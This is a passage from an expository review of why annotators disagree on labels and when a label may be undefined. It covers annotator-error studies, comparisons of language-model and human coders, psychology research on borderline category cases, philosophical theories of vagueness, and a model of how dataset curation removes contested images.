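*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses these judgements to investigate what kind of disagreement the dataset contains. It divides the causes of a label into the difficulty of the item, the annotator's lasting tendencies, passing influences such as tiredness, and differences in what each annotator takes the right answer to be. It defines error in two ways, as a departure from the consensus label and as a label that the annotator who gave it later rejected.

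The results depended heavily on how error was defined. The odds of departing from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others. This comparison is partly circular, because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items from the pattern of labels. But the odds that annotators would reject their own labels were about a third lower on the ambiguous items. If the disagreement there had come mostly from slips, annotators should have rejected more of those labels.

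Self-rejection is an imperfect measure of error, though, because some people are much more self-critical than others. The study estimates that a typical annotator would reject about 7 percent of her own labels, compared with about 2 percent for someone one standard deviation more lenient and 21 percent for someone one standard deviation stricter. An annotator may also stand by a wrong answer.

Chew and colleagues also propose a test of whether a task has one shared truth or an individual truth for each annotator. They model the chance that a judge will accept a label, and estimate how much this chance varies with the item, the judge, the person who wrote the label, and the pairing of writer and judge. If the truth is shared, most of the variation should come from the items, since everyone struggles with the same ones. If each annotator has their own truth, the variation should come mainly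 from the writers and the pairings, because some people consistently accept each other's reasoning and others don't.

In VariErr, the variance was 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairings and 0.02 for writers. Chew and colleagues conclude that the dataset is closer to having individual truths. Their criterion doesn't clearly support this, because items account for several times as much variance as writers and pairings together. The variance for judges may be large only because some judges were stricter about everybody's explanations. The pairings include the four in which annotators judged their own work, so annotators who tended to approve of their own reasoning could have raised the variance for pairings. With only four annotators, none of the figures for people can be very precise.

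Chew and colleagues acknowledge that even if the same annotators consistently agreed with each other, this would not prove that several answers are right. Two people may agree because they rely on the same bad shortcut, such as assuming that one statement follows from another because they share many words. Large variance between items is also ambiguous, because people may struggle with an item whether its label is undefined or fixed but hard to work out.

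### Discussion, and the question annotators were asked

Annotators could instead discuss their disagreement. One of the four dissenters on the "head examined" comment might say that she hadn't seen the thread, and change her answer once she has. Another might say that he doesn't consider people who share an opinion to be a group. If nobody can find anything in the coding rule that shows he is wrong, the annotators have found a gap in it. The English annotators of ToxiREX did something similar when they reviewed their disagreements.

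When annotators discuss a disagreement, the outcome is harder to interpret than the reasons they give. They may agree because someone pointed out a decisive fact, because the less confident ones gave way, or because they adopted a convention to get the job done. They may also fail to agree on a question that has a definite answer, as some doctors did when diagnosing Parkinson's disease.

The likely causes of disagreement also depend on what the annotators were asked to do. Röttger and colleagues call a task descriptive if it invites annotators to give their own views, and prescriptive if it asks them to apply a rule regardless of those views. On a prescriptive task, differences of outlook should not affect the labels as long as everyone follows the instructions. The remaining causes are slips, missing facts, misreadings of the rule and gaps in the rule.

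A developer can investigate why annotators disagree by asking some for their own opinions of a set of comments and asking others to apply a rule to the same comments. If the disagreement disappears when people apply the rule, it probably reflected their personal views. If it remains, the problem may be in the rule or in the information the developer supplied. But annotators don't always follow the rule they are given, as the short definition in the Röttger experiment showed.

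Some labels may be undefined even on a descriptive task. Chew and colleagues give the example of the remark "Oh, that's just perfect", which an annotator might call offensive in one session and harmless in the next. She may have no settled view of whether it offends her, and then her opinion doesn't determine a label.

### Different annotators, same difficult texts

If the texts or the coding rule cause the disagreement, a completely different set of annotators should have trouble with the same texts. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested this on 14 published political-science studies in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. From each study, they chose one yes-or-no question, such as whether a campaign message attacks an opponent, and drew 100 texts at random from the study's collection. Most of the studies' coding rules had not been published, so the researchers used a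 language model to draft reconstructions from the articles and checked the drafts themselves.

Three kinds of annotator then applied the same rules. The researchers, who were doctoral students in political science, labelled all 1,400 texts, as did 13 language models released between May 2024 and April 2026. In addition, 165 crowd workers, people in the United States who do small paid tasks online, each labelled 20 texts from one task: ten on which the models' labels had differed most and ten on which they had differed least. The researchers did not discuss difficult texts with each other, because they might have developed shared interpretations that were missing from the written rules and unavailable to the models.

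The researchers agreed very well on some tasks and hardly at all on others. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87 for attacks on opponents but −0.02 for emotive rhetoric in parliamentary speeches, which is no better than chance. Nakamura and colleagues divided the tasks into seven with an alpha above 0.4, averaging 0.61, and seven with a lower alpha, averaging 0.28. All the models except the oldest agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other, at 0.47 to 0.64 on the more reliable tasks and 0.29 to 0.44 on the others.

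To measure how much the models disagreed about a text, Nakamura and colleagues used Gini impurity. If a share p of the models answers "yes", the impurity is

2p(1 − p)

This is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. It is twice the variance of a single label, so it is no better than the variance at separating wavering from lasting differences. The table gives the average for texts on which the three researchers agreed and for texts on which they split, with the number of texts in parentheses.

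| | Researchers unanimous | Researchers split |
|---|---|---|
| Seven more reliable tasks | 0.075 (565) | 0.250 (135) |
| Seven less reliable tasks | 0.085 (440) | 0.239 (260) |

The models disagreed about three times as much on texts that had split the researchers. Independent mistakes wouldn't produce this pattern, because a researcher's mistake has no effect on a language model. Still, the models' average impurity on these texts was 0.250, which is roughly the value when two of the 13 models dissent, so on average the models leaned clearly one way even here.

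The models also tended to agree with the majority when the researchers split. Nakamura and colleagues compared the models with one researcher at a time. In the more reliable tasks, the models matched that researcher on about 66 percent of the texts where the other two disagreed. That researcher must have been in the majority on those texts, so the models agreed with the majority at that rate. This may be partly because "no" was the more common answer in many tasks, but it would also make sense if some of the split texts had a correct label that one researcher missed.

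The crowd workers also disagreed more on the texts that divided the models. The average impurity of their labels was 0.24 on the texts that divided the models least and 0.38 on those that divided them most. After Nakamura and colleagues controlled for which task each worker had done, the workers' political knowledge, news habits and education did not reliably predict how well they agreed with the researchers.

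Lack of expertise doesn't seem to explain the disagreement either. Five specialists labelled texts from two of the tasks, one on climate change as a security threat and one on fiscal policy. They agreed with each other 93 percent of the time on texts that the models found easy, but only 60 percent on texts that divided the models. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only 20 texts of each kind and crowd workers' agreement with each other was no lower on the texts that divided the models.

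Nakamura and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the texts and the rules. The evidence points to something the annotators had in common, but that could be the difficulty of the texts, since a text, like a medical image, can be hard to label even though its label is fixed. The models don't provide fully independent evidence either, because they learn from human writing and may have picked up people's habits for dealing with unclear cases.

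Some of the examples are better candidates for undefined labels. The rule for emotive rhetoric asked whether a speaker used emotionally charged words to evoke feelings, and several contested speeches contained the thanks and praise that members of parliament routinely offer each other. Knowing more about the speech might not help an annotator decide whether such courtesies count, because the rule doesn't mention them. Nakamura and colleagues also tested whether general features of language, including rare words, negation and hedging, predict disagreement. Text length was the only feature that clearly predicted disagreement among the researchers, and none clearly predicted it among the models. They suspect that disagreement depends on how a particular passage relates to a particular rule.

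They also tested repeat labelling with seven of the models, running each one ten times on the same text with a setting that lets its answers vary. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, changed its answer at least once on 41 percent of the texts the researchers had disagreed on, compared with 11 percent of the others. Another, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its answer on about 2 percent of the texts in each group. An annotator who never changes an answer may therefore just be consistent by temperament or design, so this consistency is weak evidence that the label is defined.

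### What a clearer rule did

The most direct way to test whether a coding rule is causing disagreement is to change it. Nakamura and colleagues did this for a task based on Schub's 2022 study of the advice American leaders received during Cold War crises. Annotators had to decide whether a text was mainly about an adversary's politics or about military matters. When the three researchers first labelled the texts, their agreement, measured by alpha, was about 0.27. After one of them revised the rule, all three labelled the same texts again, and alpha rose to about 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the researchers, although two of the smaller models agreed less.

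The researchers were not ideal subjects for this experiment. They had designed the study, they expected a clearer rule to help, and they had already seen the texts. Some of the improvement could have come from practice.

The crowd workers provide a better comparison because Nakamura and colleagues randomly assigned them to the original or the revised rule. Average impurity was 0.42 among the ten people given the original rule and 0.29 among the twelve given the revised one. The groups were small, and the increase in the workers' agreement with the researchers was not statistically significant, but neither practice nor a wish to confirm the hypothesis can explain the reduction in disagreement.

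It is less clear why the revised rule was better. The two versions printed in the appendix have the same definition and criteria, although Nakamura and colleagues describe the revised one as having clearer definitions and more explicit criteria. The main difference is that the revised version adds four worked examples, two political and two military. If annotators used the versions as printed, the examples account for most of the improvement.

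To check whether their main result depended on having reconstructed the rules themselves, Nakamura and colleagues repeated the analysis on three further studies with detailed coding rules written by other researchers. The models again disagreed more on texts that the three authors disagreed about. In the two studies that had preserved the original annotators' individual labels, the models also disagreed more on texts that those annotators had labeled differently, although one of these differences was just short of statistical significance. More detailed rules had therefore not eliminated the difficult texts.

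### Does a clearer rule uncover an answer or create one?

A rise in agreement doesn't show whether the old rule already contained the answer. Adding "people who share an opinion count as a group" to the developer's rule makes the "head examined" comment toxic, but she could instead add "people who merely share an opinion do not count as a group", which makes it non-toxic. If the annotators follow the revised rule, either sentence turns a six-to-four split into perfect agreement, but the gold labels are opposite. At least one of the sentences must therefore have changed or added to the old rule, and if the old rule didn't settle whether such people count as a group, both did.

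In other cases, a clarification reveals an answer that the rule already contained. Perhaps the original rule defined a group on its third page as "any set of people with something in common", and four annotators had not read that far. Moving the definition to the top of the first page would help them see it, and they would probably accept that their earlier labels were mistakes. But annotators who had faced a real gap in the rule could reasonably say that they were right to answer as they did and that the rule had since changed.

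It is harder to tell when a developer had a definite idea of what she meant by "group" but didn't write it down. If the coding rule is only the written text, her clarification creates an answer. If the rule includes what she intended, the label was already defined, but her annotators had no way of knowing it. For many purposes it seems reasonable to include her intention, since the annotators are trying to apply her concept. But she can't have had every comment in mind. Often she will first consider the question when a comment raises it, and then she has to decide.

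The experiment with Schub's texts looks more like uncovering what Schub meant by the categories. The worked examples came from the original study, so they gave annotators information about how Schub understood them. The three researchers converged under the revised rule, and they disagreed with the original study's independently assigned labels about as often as they disagreed with each other. This supports the idea that what Schub meant determined many of the labels, though it can't establish that every contested text had a correct label.

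A stronger test would be to ask several people to clarify the same rule separately, without showing them how annotators had voted. If all their versions gave a contested text the same label, that label was probably implicit in the original rule, although the people might also share a habit that the rule does not require. If their versions gave the text opposite labels but agreed on all the clear cases, that would be good evidence that the original rule left the contested label undefined. Nakamura and colleagues tested only one revision, so their results can't show how often separate revisions would conflict in this way.

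Developers can also produce agreement by imposing a rule, such as telling annotators to answer "no" whenever they are unsure. Nakamura and colleagues warn that this may make the labels a less valid measure of the concept. Annotators would agree on the label, but a researcher could not tell how many of the "no" answers meant "unclear".

### Calculating an average when some labels are undefined

Researchers often need labels in order to calculate something else, such as the share of comments on a site that are toxic. If some labels are undefined, so is the exact share. Nakamura and colleagues propose calculating the lowest and highest values it could take:

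lowest share = clear positives / all texts

highest share = (clear positives + ambiguous texts) / all texts

Suppose that 20 of 100 texts are ambiguous, and that 30 of the other 80 are positive. The share of positive texts is 30/100 = 0.30 if every ambiguous text counts as negative, and 50/100 = 0.50 if every one counts as positive. So the share lies between 0.30 and 0.50, and labelling more carefully under the same rule won't narrow that range. A researcher who drops the ambiguous texts will report 30/80 = 0.375, which looks precise but describes only the clear texts.

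The gap between the bounds equals the share of ambiguous texts, so the result depends on identifying those texts correctly. Nakamura and colleagues advise treating a text as ambiguous whenever a reviewer can't rule out a defensible alternative label. A reviewer who is too cautious makes the range wider than necessary, but missing an ambiguous text could make it too narrow. Reviewers do miss them, as annotators did when Kenyon-Dean and colleagues offered a "complicated" label.

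Nobody can review every text in a large collection, so Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement among language models as a first guess and correct it with a random sample. For example, in a collection of 1,000 texts, the models might disagree enough on 200 to flag them as ambiguous. Reviewers then read 100 texts chosen at random. The models flagged 20 of these 100, but the reviewers consider only 12 of the 100 ambiguous. The models overcounted by 8 in a tenth of the collection, so the corrected estimate is 200 − 80 = 120 ambiguous texts, and the bounds will be 0.12 apart.

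A common alternative is to pick one annotator's label at random for each text, calculate the result, and repeat this many times to see how much the result varies. Nakamura and colleagues consider this appropriate when each text has a correct label and the only uncertainty is which annotator found it. If the label is undefined, the average result measures something different, because it depends on how many annotators happened to favor each interpretation.

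They tried their method on Arias's study of whether countries describe climate change as a security threat in UN speeches. After writing a detailed coding rule, they reviewed 200 passages and judged 24 ambiguous. One referred to a grave threat to humanity's survival without explicitly calling climate change a security issue. Conventional methods, which require a single label for every passage, gave much more precise estimates of which countries were more likely to use such language. But a researcher could reverse the direction of an estimated effect by choosing among the defensible labels for the ambiguous passages.

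## Do people disagree most about borderline cases, and is there a right answer there?

Many of the comments and speeches that divide annotators look like borderline cases, where a term neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Psychologists have studied such cases since the 1970s using everyday words like "furniture" and "sport", which people apply without a coding rule. Philosophers have argued for much longer about whether questions about borderline cases have right answers.

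### Chairs, cucumbers and bookends

In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) gave 30 students 540 item-category pairs, such as "apple" and "fruit". The students decided whether each item belonged to its category, then repeated the task in a second session. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category. The first group agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, and they gave the same answers both times. On moderately typical items, such as bookends as furniture, they disagreed with each other and often with their own earlier answers.

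According to Verheyen, White and Égré in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (2019), 17 percent of answers across all the pairs went against the majority and 12 percent changed between sessions. They put the interval between sessions at one month, though another account gives only "a few weeks". They also cite a 2006 replication with similar rates of 19 and 10 percent.

The averages are low because the lists contained many easy items. *The Probabilistic Threshold Model* gives the figures for one of the hardest. The students said a parachute is a vehicle 52 percent of the time, and 30 percent of them changed their answer. The within-person part of the variance is half the share who change, so here it is 0.15. The total variance for a 52–48 split is about 0.25, which leaves about 0.10 for lasting differences between the students. With only 30 students these figures are rough,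 but they suggest that students' wavering contributed more to the split than lasting differences between them.

### The threshold curve

Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, used McCloskey and Glucksberg's published figures to test an explanation of this pattern. On his account, people remember a prototype of each category, a summary of what an ideal or average member is like. They say that an item belongs to the category if it is similar enough to the prototype. The degree of similarity they require varies between people and from one occasion to the next.

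If these cut-offs follow a bell curve, the share of "yes" answers should rise with typicality along an S-shaped curve. It should stay near zero for very atypical items, climb steeply through the middle and level off near 100 percent. Disagreement should be greatest halfway up, where an item is similar enough to meet half of the cut-offs.

Hampton analyzed 482 items in 17 categories. After he adjusted the typicality ratings for differences between categories, the best-fitting curve was

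z = −2.91 + 0.57 × typicality

The normal distribution converts z into a share of "yes" answers, with a z of 0 corresponding to 50 percent. For items with adjusted ratings of 3, 5.1 and 7, the curve predicts that about 12 percent, 50 percent and about 86 percent of people will say yes, respectively.

The curve accounted for 86 percent of the variance in the shares of "yes" answers. Some of that fit came from easy items like "bee" in the category "bird", which almost everybody rejects. But predicted and actual shares still had a correlation of 0.85 across the 324 items on which between 5 and 95 percent of answers were "yes". One group's typicality ratings therefore predicted fairly well how another group would divide, which would not happen if the second group's disagreements were random slips.

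Thirty-six items were far from the curve. Students called whales, porpoises and seals fish less often than their typicality predicted, and called tomatoes and olives fruit more often. To find out why, Hampton asked 20 more students to classify the items with two extra options, "only technically speaking a member" and "technically speaking not a member". The answers suggested that people gave unfamiliar items low typicality ratings even when they accepted them as members, and gave high ratings to things merely associated with a category, such as orange juice with fruit. They also suggested that, with animals, people paid more attention to biology when deciding on membership than when rating typicality.

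The extra options also showed that some students thought there was a technical answer but disagreed about what it was. In the fish category, the items that some called "only technically" fish tended to be the ones that others called "technically not" fish, including sharks, stingrays and seahorses. Hampton suggests that the students may have used both options simply to mark a borderline case, or may have believed that biology had an answer they did not know. Biology does have an answer for sharks, which are fish. So an item can be in the middle of the curve because people lack a fact, although it is much harder to think of a fact that would settle whether bookends are furniture.

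### Different cut-offs or different meanings?

Two people may disagree about whether chess is a sport because one thinks sports are competitive games and the other thinks they require physical effort. Verheyen and colleagues call this criterial vagueness. Two people who both require physical effort may still disagree about whether hiking takes enough of it, which is degree vagueness. Researchers had usually assumed that when individuals change their own answers, they have changed only their cut-off for how much is enough.

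Verheyen and colleagues had 60 Belgian students classify 132 items, most of them borderline cases, twice, about a month apart. Three of the six categories were ordinary (fish, sports and tools), and the rest were more unusual, such as things you would rescue from a burning house. The students changed 16 percent of their answers for the ordinary categories and 19 percent for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Every student gave the same answer both times for only eight items, all of them clear members of their categories, such as goldfish and hammers.

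Adopting a stricter cut-off changes a person's answers differently from adopting a new criterion. A student who becomes stricter about effort will accept fewer activities as sports, but will keep the most strenuous ones. A student who starts to think of sports as competitive games may accept chess and drop hiking. Verheyen and colleagues used a statistical model that groups people by which items they favor and also estimates how strict each person is. They found that 73 percent of the students moved from one group to another for at least one of the six categories.

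That makes changes of criterion sound more common than they were. In any one category, only about one in five of the students who had answered inconsistently had moved between groups. The researchers had also chosen categories in which earlier studies had found two groups. Individuals do sometimes change criterion, but most of the inconsistency seems to have come from shifting cut-offs or chance.

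People may not notice that they use a word differently from others. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti et al., 2023) used people's judgements of similarity and features to estimate that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty distinguishable meanings in the population. It also found that people overestimate how many others share their own meaning. If one person uses "sport" for competitive games and another uses it for physical exertion, they may give different answers about whether chess is a sport, but both may be right and they do not really disagree.

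### Black's consistency profile

In *Vagueness* (1937), the philosopher Max Black proposed a way to measure how vague a word is from how its users divide over a series of cases that differ by small steps. For each case, he divides the number of judgements that apply the word by the number that withhold it. The value this ratio approaches as judgements accumulate is the word's consistency of application to that case. Plotting this value along the series gives the word's consistency profile.

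The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates vagueness with an example in which 100 people judge whether men of different heights are tall. Each person has a cut-off height, and the cut-offs are normally distributed around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm.

| Height | "Tall" | "Not tall" | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 cm | 2 | 98 | 0.02 |
| 175 cm | 16 | 84 | 0.19 |
| 180 cm | 50 | 50 | 1 |
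| 185 cm | 84 | 16 | 5.25 |
| 190 cm | 98 | 2 | 49 |

People are most divided where the consistency is 1, meaning that as many people apply the word as withhold it. The profile changes more gradually for vaguer words. If the cut-offs had a standard deviation of 10 cm, only 69 of 100 people would call the 185 cm man tall, and the consistency would be 2.2 instead of 5.25. If a word were perfectly precise and everyone applied it correctly, everyone would apply it on one side of the boundary and nobody would on the other.

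The profile doesn't require anyone to say where the borderline cases begin, but it can't show why people are divided. Suppose the same 100 people judge by eye whether each man is over 180 cm, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 5 cm. They would produce the same table, with "over 180 cm" in place of "tall". Yet each of these questions has a right answer, which anyone could find with a tape measure.

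### What could further inquiry settle?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness* distinguishes relative from absolute borderline cases. A relative borderline case is one that some particular method can't settle. A mother may be unable to tell by looking whether her son is obese, but she can calculate his body mass index, and if that leaves her in doubt she can consult a chart of weight for height. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method would settle the matter. The men judged by eye are relative borderline cases of "over 180 cm". When an input's label is undefined because a coding rule is vague, the input is an absolute borderline case of one of the rule's terms.

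The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described absolute borderline cases in 1902. He attributed the uncertainty to the speaker's indeterminate "habits of language" rather than to anyone's ignorance. In a passage that Black quotes, Peirce says such a speaker might take a statement to exclude a case one day and admit it another, which is close to what happened with the parachute.

It is difficult to show that no method could settle a question. "Where does the tail of a snake begin?" sounds unanswerable, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy the tail can be found by tracing down from the rib cage. Learning that identical twins have different fingerprints sometimes let detectives work out which twin had committed a murder. The philosopher Israel Scheffler concluded from cases where people gave up too early that nobody should ever end an inquiry by calling the question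 indeterminate. That seems too strong, since it would oblige us to keep investigating how many grains make a heap. But an annotator who can't think of a fact that would settle a label may have overlooked one.

One of Hampton's earlier experiments shows how hard it is to rule out missing facts as a cause of disagreement, even in an invented case. He told people about an animal whose parents were both zebras but which, after a special diet, looked and behaved like a horse. Only a third said it was really a zebra. They all knew about its parents, diet and appearance, so they may have disagreed about which of these matters. But Hampton notes that some may have believed the diet had changed the animal's physical nature, which would be a disagreement about biology.

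Making a word more precise changes the question instead of answering it. Suppose someone cuts one head off a two-headed man, and we ask whether the man has been decapitated. If we stipulate that "decapitate" means "remove a head", the answer is yes, but ordinary usage supports that meaning no more than it supports "make headless". Black makes a similar point about the sentence "The hall was half full." If we replace it with "Exactly half of the seats were taken", one extra person makes the new sentence false but not the old one.

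### Five accounts of an even split

Much of the philosophical debate about borderline cases concerns the ancient sorites paradox. A one-day-old human being is a child, and somebody who is a child on one day is surely still a child on the next. Repeating that step 36,499 times leads to the conclusion that a person 36,500 days old, who is nearly a hundred, is a child. The obvious response is to reject the step, but in standard logic that implies there is some day on which a person is a child and the next day is not.

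Philosophers have responded in several ways, which also lead to different views of the students who divided almost evenly over the parachute.

| View | Is a parachute a vehicle? | Which students were right? |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | Either it is or it isn't, but nobody can know which | One side |
| Supervaluationism | "Yes" is neither true nor false | Neither side |
| Degree theories | "Yes" is partly true, perhaps to degree 0.5 | Each side to some degree |
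| Contextualism | It depends on the context in which someone uses the word | Possibly both, if their contexts differed |
| Faultless disagreement | Competent speakers may answer either way | Neither side made a mistake |

Epistemicists accept that childhood has a last day. Timothy Williamson, the best-known of them, argues that we can't know which day it is because knowledge requires a margin for error. Anyone who correctly judged that somebody was still a child on that day would be right by luck. On his view, the boundary depends on how a great many speakers use the word "child", and is as unpredictable as the weather far in advance.

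If epistemicism is true, vagueness never makes a label undefined in the strict sense, because the facts about usage settle every case. This makes little practical difference, since annotators can't discover the answer in borderline cases however carefully they look. Many philosophers find it incredible that our rough habits of speech could determine the exact day on which someone becomes old. Hartry Field denies that a rational person could fear having just crossed that threshold. An epistemicist can reply that if someone bet against each day being the threshold, he would have to lose one of the bets, or he could never become old. But this reply assumes that he becomes old on a particular day, which is what the critics dispute.

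Supervaluationists call each admissible way of making a word precise a sharpening. They count a statement as true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither. A chair is furniture on every sharpening of "furniture", but bookends are furniture on only some. "Either bookends are furniture or they aren't" is still true, because every sharpening makes one half of it true.

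This account is the closest of the five to the idea of an undefined label. The developer's rule could be made more precise by counting people who share an opinion as a group, or by not counting them as one. If both versions are admissible, the rule does not settle the label of the "head examined" comment.

Supervaluationism has an awkward consequence too. Every sharpening of "child" gives childhood a last day, so "childhood has a last day" is true, even though we can't truly say of any particular day that it is the last. It may also be unclear which sharpenings are admissible, just as nobody can say exactly when twilight, the borderline between day and night, begins. If the same is true of coding rules, some labels will be borderline cases of "undefined", and we should not expect a clean division between defined and undefined labels.

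Degree theorists assign truth values between 0 (completely false) and 1 (completely true). One could use the share of "yes" answers as the degree. Hampton does something similar in his later *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (2007), where he uses the share to measure how far an item belongs to a category. He distinguishes degree of membership from typicality. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, but both have a membership degree of 1 because almost everybody accepts them as birds.

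However, the share depends on who is answering. If half of one group calls a 180 cm man tall, perhaps only 20% of a group with stricter standards would, and it is not obvious why that should make "he is tall" less true. Shares also reflect ignorance, as they did for sharks. Treating them as degrees of truth therefore makes sense only after ruling out other causes of disagreement.

Logicians also object to how the theory handles "or". In the usual version, an "or" statement is as true as its truer half. If "he is tall" and "he is of average height" are each true to degree 0.5, then so is "he is tall or of average height". But most of us would assert the combined statement much more confidently than either half.

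Contextualists hold that the boundary of a vague word moves with the context. A man can be tall for an eighteenth-century Frenchman without being tall for a basketball player. But some cases remain borderline even when the comparison group is fixed, so contextualists must also posit smaller shifts in the boundary. Hampton reports a test of whether people in categorization experiments disagree because they aren't given a context. Some people classified borderline items after reading an elaborate scenario, and others classified them without one. The scenario reduced neither disagreement nor inconsistency. This is evidence that the lack of a stated context doesn't explain the disagreement, though a person's standard could still shift from moment to moment during a task.

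The last view in the table is a claim about the speakers and is compatible with more than one theory of truth. Verheyen and colleagues write that researchers have not regarded differences over borderline items as mistakes since giving up the idea that ordinary concepts have strict definitions, and instead call them faultless disagreement or permissible variation. If "vehicle" has no strict definition, it is hard to say what the students on either side got wrong.

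In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Roy Sorensen argues against treating both answers as permissible. Somebody who spells "judgment" without the extra "e" doesn't lose confidence on learning that "judgement" is also allowed. But if you learn that your ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy", you should stop believing that it is seaworthy. If "yes" were one of two permitted ways to describe the ferry, you would have no reason to give it up. The example is persuasive partly because the stakes are high and calling the ferry borderline suggests something about its condition. By contrast, somebody who calls bookends furniture might happily keep doing so after hearing that half of other people disagree.

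The students agreed on clear cases, but they disagreed about borderline cases and sometimes changed their minds about them. All five views are compatible with this, so more data of the same kind wouldn't settle which view is correct or whether bookends are furniture.

### From disagreement to indeterminacy, and from agreement to an answer

Questions that aren't vague can produce the same pattern of answers. Hampton's example of a matter of fact is whether 349,231 is prime. Suppose we ask people to classify a list of numbers as prime or not prime, with a few seconds for each and no calculator. Nearly everyone will accept 7 and reject 1,000, but they will probably split on 349,231, and many will give a different answer a month later. The results would look very much like those for chairs, cucumbers and bookends. But 349,231 is 17 × 20,543, so it is not prime, and the people who said it was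 are wrong.

Disagreement about whether bookends are furniture is better evidence that the label is undefined, because the meaning of "furniture" depends on how people use the word. If competent speakers know everything relevant about bookends, have the same concept of furniture in mind, think carefully, and still split evenly, it is reasonable to conclude that usage does not settle the question. (An epistemicist would say that usage settles it in a way nobody can trace.) The definition of "prime" settles the status of every number, whatever people say, so disagreement about 349,231 is not evidence that its label is undefined.

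Coding rules fall somewhere in between. When a rule's wording settles a case, it works like the definition of "prime", and annotators who disagree must include some who are wrong. But rules also contain everyday words like "insult" and "group", and what these apply to depends on how people use them. Disagreement is evidence that a label is undefined only when it is about whether such a word applies, and when the annotators know the facts and understand the word in the same way. McCloskey and Glucksberg's students may have met these conditions for bookends, but probably not for sharks.

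Agreement can also be misleading. Black included an experiment in which people had to divide a series at a single point, and he recognized that they might tend to choose the middle. He suggested lengthening both ends of the series, or pasting it round a cylinder so that it had no middle. Suppose ten people all divide a strip of colors running from yellow to orange at the center because it is the center. They would agree because of how the strip is laid out, and if we added more orange at one end, they might all agree on a different line.

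People can also share a habit of classification. Students called stoves and refrigerators furniture less often than typicality predicted. Hampton suspected that they had already classed these as appliances and assumed that a thing belongs to only one category. His follow-up study gave this some support for man-made objects. If everyone had this habit, they might agree that a stove isn't furniture even though nothing they knew about furniture ruled it out.

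That example is less clear-cut than the strip of colors, because a habit that all speakers share for long enough may become part of a word's meaning. If everyone refuses to call stoves furniture, perhaps stoves aren't furniture. Speakers are least likely to have such a habit for things they have rarely had to classify, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry leads us to expect absolute borderline cases among unfamiliar things.

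## Do people disagree more about inputs unlike those seen before?

If unfamiliar things are often borderline cases, people should disagree about them more than about familiar ones. A developer could then look for inputs with undefined labels by using one of the many existing methods for detecting inputs unlike those in the training data. But an unfamiliar input can have a clear label, and people also disagree about some common inputs.

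### Novel is not the same as undefined

The two properties can occur in any combination:

| | Defined label | Undefined label |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | An ordinary photograph of a cat, to be sorted as cat or dog | The "head examined" comment, when the training data is full of similar remarks |
| Novel | A 6 drawn in an odd style but still clearly a 6, to be sorted as a digit | A photograph of a radio, to be sorted as cat or dog |

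The radio example comes from *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure* (Wang and Aitchison, 2021), where "OOD" stands for "out-of-distribution", another term for novel. The radio's label is undefined for a different reason from the comment's. A radio is clearly neither a cat nor a dog, but annotators have to choose one of the two. Adding a "neither" option would give the radio a defined label. An extra option wouldn't do the same for the comment, because annotators still wouldn't know whether people who share an opinion are a group.

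Novelty also depends on the observer. A radio is novel to a classifier trained on cats and dogs, but every annotator has seen one. It is harder to say what is novel to people because, as Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, they have a lifetime of varied experience instead of a fixed training set. So whether people disagree more about inputs that are new to a model is a separate question from whether they disagree more about inputs that are new to them.

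### A model of how contested images are removed

Wang and Aitchison connect novelty to undefined labels through curation, the process by which the makers of a dataset decide what to include. They start from an earlier model by Aitchison, which works as follows:

1. S annotators each label an image without consulting each other. Each of them chooses label y with probability p_y.
2. If they all choose the same label, the image goes into the dataset with that label.
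3. If anyone disagrees, the image is left out, and the model treats its label as undefined.

The chance that all S annotators choose a particular label y is p_y multiplied by itself S times, or p_y^S. Adding this up over all the labels gives the chance that they agree on something, so the chance that the image is left out is

P(undefined) = 1 − Σ p_y^S

Suppose there are two labels, "cat" and "dog", and p is the probability that an annotator picks the more popular one. If annotators choose at random, p is 0.5. Three annotators will then all say "cat" one time in eight and all say "dog" one time in eight, so they will disagree, and the image will be excluded, 75 percent of the time. The table gives the chance of exclusion for other values of p.

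| Probability of the more popular label | Three annotators | Ten annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.998 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.994 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neither three nor ten annotators separate sensible images from nonsensical ones very well. Suppose that, of 1,000 photographs, 900 are beyond dispute, 80 are fairly clear (nine in ten people label them the same way, so p is 0.9), and 20 are of radios. Three annotators would exclude about 22 of the fairly clear photographs and 15 of the radios, leaving five radios in the dataset labeled as cats or dogs. Ten annotators would probably exclude every radio, but also about 52 of the fairly clear photographs, which would then make up most of the exclusions.

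Curation also makes the surviving labels look more certain than they are. If each annotator has a 90 percent chance of choosing the more popular label, then when three annotators agree, they agree on that label about 99.9 percent of the time. The labels used to train a classifier on the surviving photographs therefore contain almost no evidence that one person in ten would have answered differently.

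Real datasets were filtered in roughly this way. Wang and Aitchison report that the student annotators of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, were told that wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly excluding one. One of the dataset's creators then checked every label. The makers of ImageNet, a much larger collection, required several crowd workers to agree on an image's category before including it.

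### What a classifier learns from the images that remain

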